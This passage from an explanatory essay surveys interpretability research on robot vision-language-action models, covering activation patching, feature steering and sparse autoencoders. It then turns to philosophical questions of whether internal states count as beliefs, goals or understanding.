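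The results for π0.5's layers are less reliable. Full activation patching needs a separate run for each layer and position, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used *attribution patching*, an estimate that takes less compute. It multiplies the change in each number by how steeply the error depends on that number. When they checked some layers with full patching, the correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For reversed directions, the estimate had the wrong sign in several of π0.5's layers.

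Wulff and Cangelosi stress that their method shows whether and where language influences the action, not whether the network interprets the language correctly. They always measured error against the original demonstration. When they changed "left" to "right" in an instruction, a gripper that correctly went to the right-hand plate would have had a large error, and so would one that went somewhere senseless. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to let the robot carry out the altered instruction, or compare its movement with a demonstration of the new task.

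### A choice of task and a path for the arm

Grant and colleagues recorded states in π0.5's action expert during one task, then gave the model a different scene and instruction and overwrote those states with the recorded ones at every step. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm's movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the new one. In the same kind of experiment, the figure was only 52.1% for SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

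Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm after moving the recorded object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the gripper went to where the object had been during the recording. They conclude that the copied states contain a movement tied to fixed positions and no concept of the task that could adapt to a new scene.

For π0.5, this is less surprising than it sounds, because Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the action expert's eighteen layers. That left hardly any computation in which the new scene could make a difference. Similarly, if a surgeon could record the nerve signals in a woman's arm as she reached for a cup and play them back after the cup had moved, her hand would go to the cup's old position, even if she knew about the move. When the researchers left the network alone, the real arm went to the object's new position.

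Their experiments on the vision-language part of the network are more relevant to whether a robot has goals. In LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the instruction distinguishes the tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of trials without an instruction. When they copied in the vision-language model's states from a run that had the instruction, it succeeded in 80%, compared with 90% normally. The copied states included what the network had computed from the images as well as the words, but in four of the five VLAs, changing only the states at the instruction's positions was enough to restore the choice of task. Random changes of the same size didn't restore it, and neither did states from the wrong task.

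A state that selects the task and leaves another part of the network to work out the movements does some of what we expect a goal to do. But a dial with ten settings could also select the task, and the robot had already practised these tasks. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if engineers could put the robot in a kitchen it had never seen, copy a state for "the red cup" into its network, and have it work out how to reach the cup.

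### Turning up "slow"

Other researchers start from single features and try to name them. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied a step in each layer that adds up many fixed lists of numbers, *w*<sub>i</sub>, each multiplied by an amount *f*<sub>i</sub> that depends on the input *x*:

output = Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) *w*<sub>i</sub>.

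Each *w*<sub>i</sub> makes some words in the network's vocabulary more likely. If many of those words relate to slowness, the researchers can put that *w*<sub>i</sub> in a "slow" group. They then hold *f*<sub>i</sub> at a fixed value for the whole group while the robot is working.

In simulation, Häon and colleagues found that OpenVLA's gripper moved 27.73% further on average when they turned up the "fast" group than when they turned up the "slow" one. They also tried this on a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, with ten trials for each condition. Turning up "low" gave the lowest paths, and turning up "slow" gave the slowest predicted movements. Turning up randomly chosen features made little difference, and neither did turning up "high" or "fast". They suggest that the robot's normal movements may already have counted as high and fast.

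The demonstrations used to adapt the model to this arm varied in height and speed but weren't labelled for either, so the model seems to have learned to connect the word "low" with low movements in its earlier training. Turning up the features worked better than adding words like "low" to the instruction. The network had a state connected with "low" that could control the arm, but the instruction only weakly influenced the movement.

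Many features don't correspond so closely to individual numbers in the network. Researchers look for these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's state from a few features at a time, chosen from a large stock. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these autoencoders and found features for 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. Depending on the model, removing a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of the concept and task combinations they tested, probably because the networks spread each concept over several features.

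The researchers also found that an accurate description of a network's state can leave out information the robot needs. One kind of autoencoder, which averaged over the 50 movements that π0.5 plans at once, captured more than 95% of the variation in the network's states. But when the researchers replaced the real states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

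### Logging what the robot believes and wants

The concept "cup" occurs both in believing that the cup is on the counter and in wanting it to be there, so a feature for "cup" is neither a belief nor a goal. Philosophers call states like these *propositional attitudes*, since each is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards something that could be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes looking for them in the workings of AI systems. He imagines a "thought log" that would list a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change.

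His model is a problem the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974. Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Dennett's intentional stance relies on behaviour, but Lewis also allowed facts about what goes on inside Karl. Engineers already have nearly all such facts about a robot's network.

According to Chalmers, most theories of what a mental state is about rely on *information*, meaning what the state correlates with in the world, or *use*, meaning what the state leads the system to do. Here is how both might apply to two entries in the cup robot's log.

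| Entry in the log | When the state should be active | What should happen if engineers switch it on |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: the red cup is on the counter | When the cup is there in view, and for a while after something hides it | The robot goes to the counter if somebody has asked for the red cup, but not otherwise |
| Goal: the owner has the red cup | When she has asked for it and doesn't have it yet, whether or not the cup is in view | The robot goes wherever its other states place the cup |

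The OpenVLA probe for which object the arm should move towards tests only for information about the target, not for a goal of reaching it. If each training scene has one usual target, the probe could predict the target from the scene alone. Chalmers also points out that someone must already know the right answers to train a probe, and he finds it unclear how to extend the method from beliefs to goals.

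Researchers can test whether a network uses stored information by editing that information. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit had changed more than one sentence. But when the prompt was about a tower in Rome, the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower. An engineer could similarly edit the cup robot's record to place the cup in the cupboard. If the robot then went to the cupboard but still produced text saying that the cup was on the counter, the record would be more like a target location for the gripper than a belief.

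Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades to develop. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows the log to contain "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind and which even a thermostat can have. An accurate log therefore wouldn't show that the robot has semantic understanding.

### Signs of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for understanding inside networks. They distinguish understanding from competence, and here they take it to consist in grasping connections. They describe three levels of understanding in language models.

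At the level of *conceptual understanding*, a network has one internal state that connects the many ways a thing can appear. An example is a feature that researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge, becoming active for descriptions of it in several languages and for pictures of it. It was also specific to that bridge, reaching its highest values for nothing else. Finally, it affected the model's output. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge.

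To count as representing cups, a state in the robot's network would have to respond to the words "cup" and "mug" and to a cup lying on its side, respond less to beakers, and move the gripper towards cups when engineers amplified it. The difficult test for robots is specificity, which means responding to cups rather than to other things. Grant and colleagues point out that objects and their usual places go together in the training data, so a feature that seems to represent the cup may represent the left end of the counter. Engineers would have to move the cup and see whether the feature still responded to it.

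At the next level, *state-of-the-world understanding*, a network represents the current state of things and can update that representation as they change. The main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states recorded what was on each of the 64 squares. When they changed the record of a square, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. For the cup robot, the equivalent would be an internal state that tracks where the cup is in the kitchen, so that altering this state makes the gripper go to the wrong place.

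*Principled understanding* requires a compact mechanism that covers many cases, like the rotations in the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock. For example, a robot might have a single mechanism for getting at any object behind another, instead of a separate habit for cups behind cereal boxes. Neither Häon and colleagues nor Grant and colleagues tested for a mechanism like this.

Beckmann and Queloz think a network can have such mechanisms and still use shortcuts. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then. A VLA might likewise have a working "cup" state but not use it in a scene where the gripper nearly always goes to the same spot.

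### Who supplies the interpretation

One objection is that the researchers put the meanings there themselves, since somebody had to decide which words were about slowness and label the 79 concepts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical version of this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. With a contrived enough translation, a researcher could find a plan for fetching a cup in a network that plays Othello. This resembles McGregor and colleagues' result that every deterministic behaviour fits some goal, and it is consistent with the view that all computation depends on an interpreter.

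The usual reply is that causal tests restrict what researchers can claim. Researchers who say that a particular state records a square of the Othello board have to predict what the network will do when they change that state, and they can be wrong. They can also be wrong about the categories. Beckmann and Queloz report that simple probes for "black" and "white" discs did badly on Othello-GPT, while probes for "mine" and "yours" were almost perfectly accurate. If researchers could read any categories they liked into the network, "black" and "white" should have worked just as well.

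This reply needs some limit on the translation. Sutter and colleagues' proof applies to *causal abstraction*, the standard researchers use when they check a proposed algorithm by intervening on a network, so interventions alone don't rule out contrived matches. Most researchers allow only simple translations, such as the weighted sum in a probe. That assumes networks store information in a simple form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Testing on new cases helps, however, because there is no particular reason to expect a complicated translation that fits one set of interventions to predict the results of the next set, with different cups in a different kitchen.

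Suppose the cup robot passed such tests, so that a simple translation of its internal states, fixed in advance, correctly predicted where it would go each time engineers altered the state that supposedly represents the cup as being on the counter. "It believes the cup is on the counter" would then describe a pattern in the robot's behaviour and also a particular state that helps cause that behaviour. Fodor requires a belief to be a state of this kind. Searle would still deny that the state is about the cup for the robot.
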